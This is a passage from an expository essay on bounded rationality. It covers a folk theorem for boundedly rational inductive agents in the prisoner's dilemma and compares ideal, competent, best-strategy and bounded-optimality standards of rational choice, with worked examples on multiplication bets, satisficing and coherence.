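In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends that both defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove what game theorists call a *folk theorem*, a result about which outcomes players can sustain when they interact repeatedly. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player strictly more than she could guarantee herself with a single fixed option, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 0.2 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives both players more, so nearly constant cooperation is possible.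 Conversely, if the agents' lists include at least the simplest advisers, neither agent ends up with less than she could guarantee herself.

The proof describes how the players sustain cooperation. Suppose both cooperate in 95% of the rounds and always estimate 0.5, which is less than they earn. They use the other 5% for tests. When one player tests an option, the other does whatever makes that option pay least, which here means defecting. An adviser who recommends defection and promises 1 therefore earns only 0.2 in every test, and his record falls by 0.8. The players cooperate because defection has paid badly whenever they tested it. Fear of later retaliation plays no part, since each cares only about the current round.

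This depends on timing. If a player tested defection while the other was cooperating, the test would have a payoff of 1 and the adviser would be right. Garrabrant describes the opposite case, an agent who explores at random against an opponent trying to imitate her. Her exploratory defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they have high payoffs. She learns to defect, and her opponent learns to expect it. The folk theorem shows that rational agents *can* learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which some other learning rules exclude. But it permits so many outcomes that we can predict little about what two such agents will do without also knowing how they schedule their tests.

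### One decision today

An agent could take the $5 in each of the first million rounds and the $10 in every round after that, and still satisfy every condition in the theory, because finitely many mistakes don't affect an average in the limit. Someone who has to choose today can therefore do whatever she likes and claim that she will improve later. This is the most serious objection to both theories, and Oesterheld and colleagues largely concede it. They say that a rational agent must learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets but need not start out that way. They also deny that we could use any theory in practice to work out what odds to offer a colleague on an unproved conjecture.

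The objection applies more to the criterion than to the particular agents who meet it. In the auction, the agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the sum of the allowances. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), her average overestimate is at most 0.09 after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 1,000. This guarantee is useful to anyone who makes a few hundred similar decisions.

She becomes open to good advice much more slowly. Suppose she is earning 0.6 a round and the tenth adviser on her list knows how to earn 0.9. He receives 1/(100n) in round n and cannot outbid the others until he has saved 0.6, which takes about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds. A more generous allowance of 1/(√n·i²) would let him outbid them in fewer than 1,000 rounds, but it would raise the limit on her average overestimate after 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to about 0.10. Both allowances meet the criterion, so it does not determine which she should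 use. The better choice depends on how many decisions she expects to make and how likely the best advice is to come from far down the list.

She also needs her decisions to be similar enough that she can use past results to judge the next one. A person who has multiplied hundreds of numbers can look back at how often bets on her answers paid off and use that record to decide how far to trust today's multiplication. Watson has no such record because he has never seen a problem like Moriarty's, and he can't learn from a wrong answer because he won't survive it.

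## Rational choice for a bounded reasoner

Watson has no record to learn from, yet most people would say he acts rationally if he reads Moriarty's note. Whether they are right depends on what "rational" means for someone who cannot work everything out. The word has at least four possible definitions, which conflict in some fairly simple cases.

### Four definitions

The strictest definition is *ideal choice*. An act is rational for an agent if a logically omniscient agent with the same evidence and utilities would choose it. If P* stands for the omniscient agent's credences, the rational act a is the one that maximises

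Σₛ P*(s) · u(a, s).

Any other act is a mistake, although lack of time or ability may excuse it.

A defender of ideal choice can say that a standard should not depend on how well people meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality similarly notes that Peano's axioms set the standard for arithmetic for children and adults alike, even though a teacher would use different methods with each. If weak arithmetic lowered the standard, the agent who thinks 9 × 7 is 64 would make no mistake when she states 10,064. Ideal choice also describes where a person's own reasoning would lead if she could finish it. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers standard theory essentially correct for someone who has reached a judgment on everything relevant to her decision and thought through all the implications.

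People are rarely in that position. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. By this standard, people need a reason other than winning to play at all.

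Under *competent choice*, an act is rational if it maximises expected utility by the agent's own credences and those credences meet a minimum standard of logical competence, such as Elga and Rayo's local coherence. The argument for this definition is that the agent can act only on her own view of the problem. Bradley accordingly aims to say what a limited decision-maker should do given her own understanding of the problem, her beliefs and her preferences. Elga and Rayo add that even someone who considers certain starting credences irrational can usefully ask what a person who has them should do.

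Decisions that regularly turn out badly can still count as competent choices. The agent who gets three multiplications in ten wrong, but thinks she gets only one in ten wrong, has coherent credences. She takes the multiplication bet over a sure £40, although at her actual error rate the bet is worth only £10 on average.

*Best-strategy choice* corrects for this. An agent's act is rational if it results from the strategy σ that maximises EU(σ, c), the expected utility of σ when carried out by someone with her competence c. This definition allows for all her mistakes, including those she doesn't know about, so by this standard the overconfident agent should take the £40. It resembles what *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* calls the "way of indirection", on which the rationality of behaviour depends on the rationality of the deliberation that produced it. Someone who used the quick test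 for primes in Halpern and colleagues' example would thus be rational to give its answer even when it was wrong.

*Bounded optimality* applies to a whole program. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, divide an agent into an architecture M, which is the machine, and a program l that runs on it. Let L be the set of all programs that M can run, and let p(E) be the probability that the agent finds itself in environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if it maximises

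Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E) over all programs l in L,

where the sum runs over the environments and V is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. An act is rational on this definition if a bounded-optimal program would produce it.

This standard can always be met, because at least one of the programs a machine can run does at least as well as all the others. Perfect rationality, by contrast, may be impossible to achieve. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but Russell and Subramanian say it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose on time. Among the programs that fit on an ordinary computer, at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions.

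The best program depends on the machine and the deadline. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a procedure with an expected reward of 0.5 takes five seconds and another with an expected reward of 0.7 takes seven. If the agent knows it has eight seconds, it should run the slower one. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slower procedure has an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the quicker one 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the figures would be 0.455 and 0.375, so the slower procedure would again be better.

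### Simon and resource-rational analysis

The economist Herbert Simon began the modern study of these questions in 1955. He wanted to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that real organisms could achieve with the information and computing power they have. He later called behaviour *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation. Procedural rationality is close to best-strategy choice, except that a procedure can be appropriate without being the best.

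Simon's best-known procedure is *satisficing*, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each is equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100, and assessing one takes £2 worth of effort. On average, someone who accepts the first offer above £50 looks at two and nets £75 − £4 = £71. With an aspiration level of £90, she looks at ten and nets £95 − £20 = £75. The best level is £80, which nets her £90 − £10 = £80. Satisficing can be an excellent strategy, but finding the right level is a further problem. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could calculate it in certain cases, but that Simon's work did not lead to a general theory of how limited agents should decide.

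Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They define the best heuristic for a person in a given situation as the h that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h],

where h ranges over the heuristics her brain can execute. The cost is what she could otherwise have done with the same time and mental resources. People do not have to solve this problem themselves. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, development and learning have already solved it for most decisions, at least approximately.

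Lieder and Griffiths present resource-rational analysis mainly as a method for finding out how people think. A researcher assumes a task and a set of mental operations, derives the best heuristic and compares it with what people do. Lieder and Griffiths say they are not offering a new standard for judging people, though the same article also calls bounded optimality a "realistic normative standard". Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that the method sometimes turns into the claim that people really are resource-rational. The method and the claim should stay separate, because a researcher can discover that people fall short of the optimum only by allowing that they might. For instance, Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks people gather more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

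A theorist also has to be careful about what she counts as a limit of the agent's mind. If the false belief that 9 × 7 is 64 belongs to the agent's program, a better program would correct it, but if it belongs to the agent's machine, even the best program has to work around it. A machine that could run only one program would be bounded-optimal whatever it did. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make the related point that for any policy one can construct some objective that it maximises. Showing that behaviour is optimal under some set of limits is therefore weak evidence of rationality unless there is independent evidence for those limits.

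### A lucky answer

Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The factors are 181 and 457. The person could find them by dividing 82,717 by 7, 11, 13 and so on through the primes, but would reach 181 only on the 39th division. At five seconds each, this would take more than three minutes. Russell and Subramanian call such a method *calculatively rational*, since it eventually gives the answer that would have been right at the start.

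Suppose she blurts out "181 and 457" as a pure guess and wins, when she could have had £5 for passing. Suppose also that all she knows about the factors of 82,717 is that they are two different three-digit primes. There are 143 such primes, which make 10,153 pairs. The last digit of 82,717 rules out about three quarters of them, so her chance of being right was roughly one in 2,500, and the expected value of her guess was about 4p.

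Under Ideal choice, her answer is the rational act because an omniscient agent would have given it. Schwarz remarks that it does not seem rational to choose at random and maximise expected utility by luck. Part of his reply is that an ideal agent already knows the answer, so she never relies on luck. A defender can therefore say that the guesser did the right thing but did not do it rationally. That is plausible, but it does not explain what she should have done instead.

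Under competent choice, she should have passed, even though she won. Her credence in each remaining pair was about 1 in 2,500, and no sensible minimum of competence requires anyone to factorise 82,717 in ten seconds.

Best-strategy choice has a problem here, because "Say '181 and 457'" is itself a strategy, and she can carry it out without error. Its expected utility as executed is £100, so by the definition she should choose it over passing. We have to judge this strategy, like MacFie's method of simply printing the answer, by how it would do over a range of problems. If the number could have been any of the 10,153 products, always saying "181 and 457" would earn about a penny on average.

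Bounded optimality includes such a range in its set of environments. Over these products, the best program for a person with ten seconds probably passes. A computer can try all 143 primes in time, so its best program does the divisions and gives the right answer. But if the set contains only 82,717, the best program for either one just answers "181 and 457".

A designer usually knows what range of problems a machine will face. The range to use for a person in an unusual situation is much less clear, and the choice can matter. If one number in ten were the product of another prime and either 7 or 11, she could try those two divisions and then pass if neither worked. This would earn her 0.1 × £100 + 0.9 × £5 = £14.50 on average, so passing at once would no longer be best.

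### A best strategy that the agent cannot identify

The agent in the earlier example multiplies 347 by 29 with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. Long multiplication is worth about £58 to her, and the shortcut of multiplying by 30 and subtracting 347 is worth about £68.60. If she wrongly believes that she is bad at borrowing, she values the shortcut at £47.30, so she uses long multiplication.

Under ideal choice, she only has to state 10,063, and it doesn't matter which method she uses. Under competent choice, using long multiplication is rational, because her mistake is a false belief about herself and not a failure of logic. Under best-strategy choice, she should have used the shortcut, so her act is not rational even if long multiplication gives her the right answer and she wins.

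This last verdict seems harsh if she had no way of knowing better. The definition also counts her as rational by luck if she tosses a coin and happens to use the shortcut. We could require that she be able to tell which strategy is best from the information she has. But then her estimate of each strategy matters more than its value as executed, and the definition becomes competent choice applied to strategies. We could instead evaluate how she selects strategies, but this leads to the regress of deciding how to decide. Russell and Subramanian raise a similar objection to I. J. Good's proposal to maximise expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Finding the best deliberation for a single decision may itself take an enormous amount of computation.

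Bounded optimality avoids the problem because a program that always uses the shortcut can be optimal for her even if it contains no evidence that the shortcut is best. The criterion suits an engineer who builds the agent and knows how well it borrows, but it does not help a person who must choose a method without that knowledge.

As a compromise, Lieder and Griffiths also define a best heuristic relative to the information that experience and evolution have provided, rather than the true environment. Suppose the available information is that two in three people with her schooling are bad at borrowing. The shortcut is then worth on average 1/3 × £68.60 + 2/3 × £47.30 = £54.40, less than the £58 from long multiplication. Long multiplication is therefore the better choice on this information, although the shortcut is in fact better for her.

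### More coherent and worse off

If a reasoner cannot be fully coherent, it seems natural to get as close as possible. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel defends a version of this advice and explains why it is better to be less irrational. According to the review *Settling the Unsettled*, reducing incoherence reduces the losses that a Dutch book can guarantee, and some ways of becoming coherent also guarantee more accurate credences.

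Neither benefit guarantees a better choice in a particular case. Suppose an agent who gets three products in ten wrong has credence 0.92 that her answer to the multiplication bet is right and credence 0.3 that it is wrong. Her credences add up to 1.22, so she is incoherent. She values the bet at 0.92 × £100 − 0.3 × £200 = £32 and takes the £40, which is the better option for her.

She then notices the incoherence and lowers both credences by the same amount, to 0.81 and 0.19, the closest coherent credences to her old ones. The new credences are more accurate, measured by squared distance from the truth, whether her answer is right or wrong. But the bet now seems worth 0.81 × £100 − 0.19 × £200 = £43, so she takes it and gets £10 on average. Her old credence that she was wrong was too high, which compensated for her overconfidence that she was right, and the correction lowered it too much.

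| | Taking the £40 before the repair | Betting after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | a mistake | rational whenever her answer is right |
| Competent choice | not rational, as her credences break a simple rule | rational |
| Best-strategy choice | rational | not rational |
| Bounded optimality | rational | not rational |

Ideal choice gives the oddest result, because by this standard the repair makes the agent act rationally more often but leaves her £30 poorer each time on average. An omniscient agent would state the correct product, which the repaired agent does seven times in ten and the unrepaired agent never does. The result for bounded optimality follows from Russell and Subramanian's view that an agent's actions matter first, whatever it thinks and whether or not it thinks at all.

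In her earlier paper on ideal agents as role models, Staffel notes that following ideal rules of practical reasoning can be disastrous for non-ideal agents.

Economists study a general version of this problem in the *theory of the second best*, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. When one condition for an optimum cannot hold, it may be best to depart from the others too. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, explains that this tends to happen when factors interact. For example, driving and drinking may each make someone happy, but doing both at once makes him worse off.

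Daoust also gives an example with credences, which uses Staffel's idea of measuring an agent's distance from the ideal. Anna has credences a in A, b in B and c in "not B". She knows that A and B are independent and that the objective probability of "A and B" is 0.5. So b + c should be 1 and, on a simplifying assumption, a · b should be 0.5. Her distance from the ideal is

(ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)².

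Her psychology also limits her to credences for which ab + bc + ca = 1. She can still meet both requirements, with credences of about 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352.

Now suppose a further limit, b(a + b)(ab − 0.5) = 0.2 + (b + c)(b + c − 1), puts those credences out of reach. The best she can do is about a = 0.892, b = 0.701 and c = 0.235, at a distance of 0.0198. Her credences in B and "not B" then add up to 0.936. Making them add up to exactly 1 would satisfy one law of probability perfectly but take her further from the ideal overall, because she would have to move ab further from 0.5, and her distance would rise to about 0.0245.

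The second equation doesn't describe anyone's mind, so the example shows that such cases are possible but not that they are common. Daoust also notes that the theorem does not apply directly to the usual Bayesian requirements, which an agent either satisfies or does not. The theorem requires quantities that vary continuously, such as Staffel's distances.

A more ordinary reason to tolerate some incoherence is that removing it takes effort. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that we should weigh coherence against other goals such as accuracy. Someone who calculates several answers and assigns each a 0.5 credence of being right and 0.5 of being wrong is coherent about each answer, but she can't use those credences to decide which answers to trust. If the best balance between these goals involves some risk of incoherence, an experimenter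 who finds that a subject is inconsistent cannot yet conclude that the subject reasons irrationally.

### Who calculates expected utility as executed

A strategy as executed has an expected utility whether or not anyone has worked it out, but somebody has to estimate it before it can guide a choice. An agent who makes the estimate herself may make the same kinds of mistakes she is trying to allow for, such as forgetting to count the loss from a wrong answer.

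An observer can often do better. Suppose a teacher marks 100 of the agent's products and finds 15 errors. He can estimate the bet's value to her as 100 − 300 × 0.15 = £55, with a standard error of about £11, so she should probably bet. But he needs some competence himself. If he also thought that 9 × 7 is 64, he would mark 10,064 as right for 347 × 29 and the correct answer, 10,063, as wrong.

His task is still easier than hers in an important respect, because he can check old sums at leisure with a calculator and doesn't need to know the answer to the one she faces now. She could check her own past work the same way if she had the time. So the logical competence needed to evaluate a strategy can be quite different from that needed to carry it out.

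Finding the best strategy is harder than comparing two. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, and they do not claim to know which is best. An observer can realistically compare only a few strategies, so he can tell the agent that one serves her better than another, but seldom that it is the best.

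The assessor also relies on the ideal standard, because he has to know the correct product to know that stating 10,063 wins the bet. Best-strategy choice and bounded optimality therefore shift the demand for correct mathematics from the person who chooses to the person who assesses her.

### Advice, evaluation and design

The definitions partly address different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a *normative* theory, which sets the standard for evaluating a decision, from a *prescriptive* theory, which recommends what people should do given that standard and their abilities. Ideal choice fits the description of a normative theory, and best-strategy choice fits that of a prescriptive theory.

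Good advice depends on what the adviser knows. If he knows that 347 × 29 is 10,063, he should tell her, which is what ideal choice recommends. If he knows only that she gets three products in ten wrong, he should tell her to take the £40. It would be useless to tell her to reason like an ideal agent. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, compares a similar ideal, updating a huge body of precise credences, to the old joke in which a tourist asks the way to Aberdeen and a local replies that he wouldn't start from here. Greco suggests that a person first pick out a small set of relevant possibilities and then apply probabilities to those. This is sensible, though much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the set.

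Competent choice is usually the fairest standard for judging whether the agent herself was reasonable. By this standard, she is not at fault for missing what she could not have seen, and she gets no credit for a lucky guess. The standard probably needs a further condition about evidence, because an agent who is overconfident because nobody has ever marked her work is in a different position from one who has seen her marks and ignored them, even if their credences are the same.

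Bounded optimality is most useful to someone who designs a procedure for others to follow. Russell and Subramanian mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department deciding which PhD applicants to admit. The department can compare procedures by their likely results, including the time they take. Dennett concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

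But the definitions sometimes give conflicting answers. Competent choice requires the agent with credences of 0.92 and 0.3 to make them coherent, while best-strategy choice requires her to leave them alone if the only effect of the repair would be to make her take a bad bet. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends largely on what other decisions she will face. With her old credences, she would pay £1.22 for a pair of tickets that together return £1, a loss of 22p. She would have to buy 137 such pairs to lose as much as she loses on average by taking the multiplication bet once. If she can look up her past results, however, she can have both coherence and the £40 by setting her credences to 0.7 and 0.3, at which she values the bet at £10.
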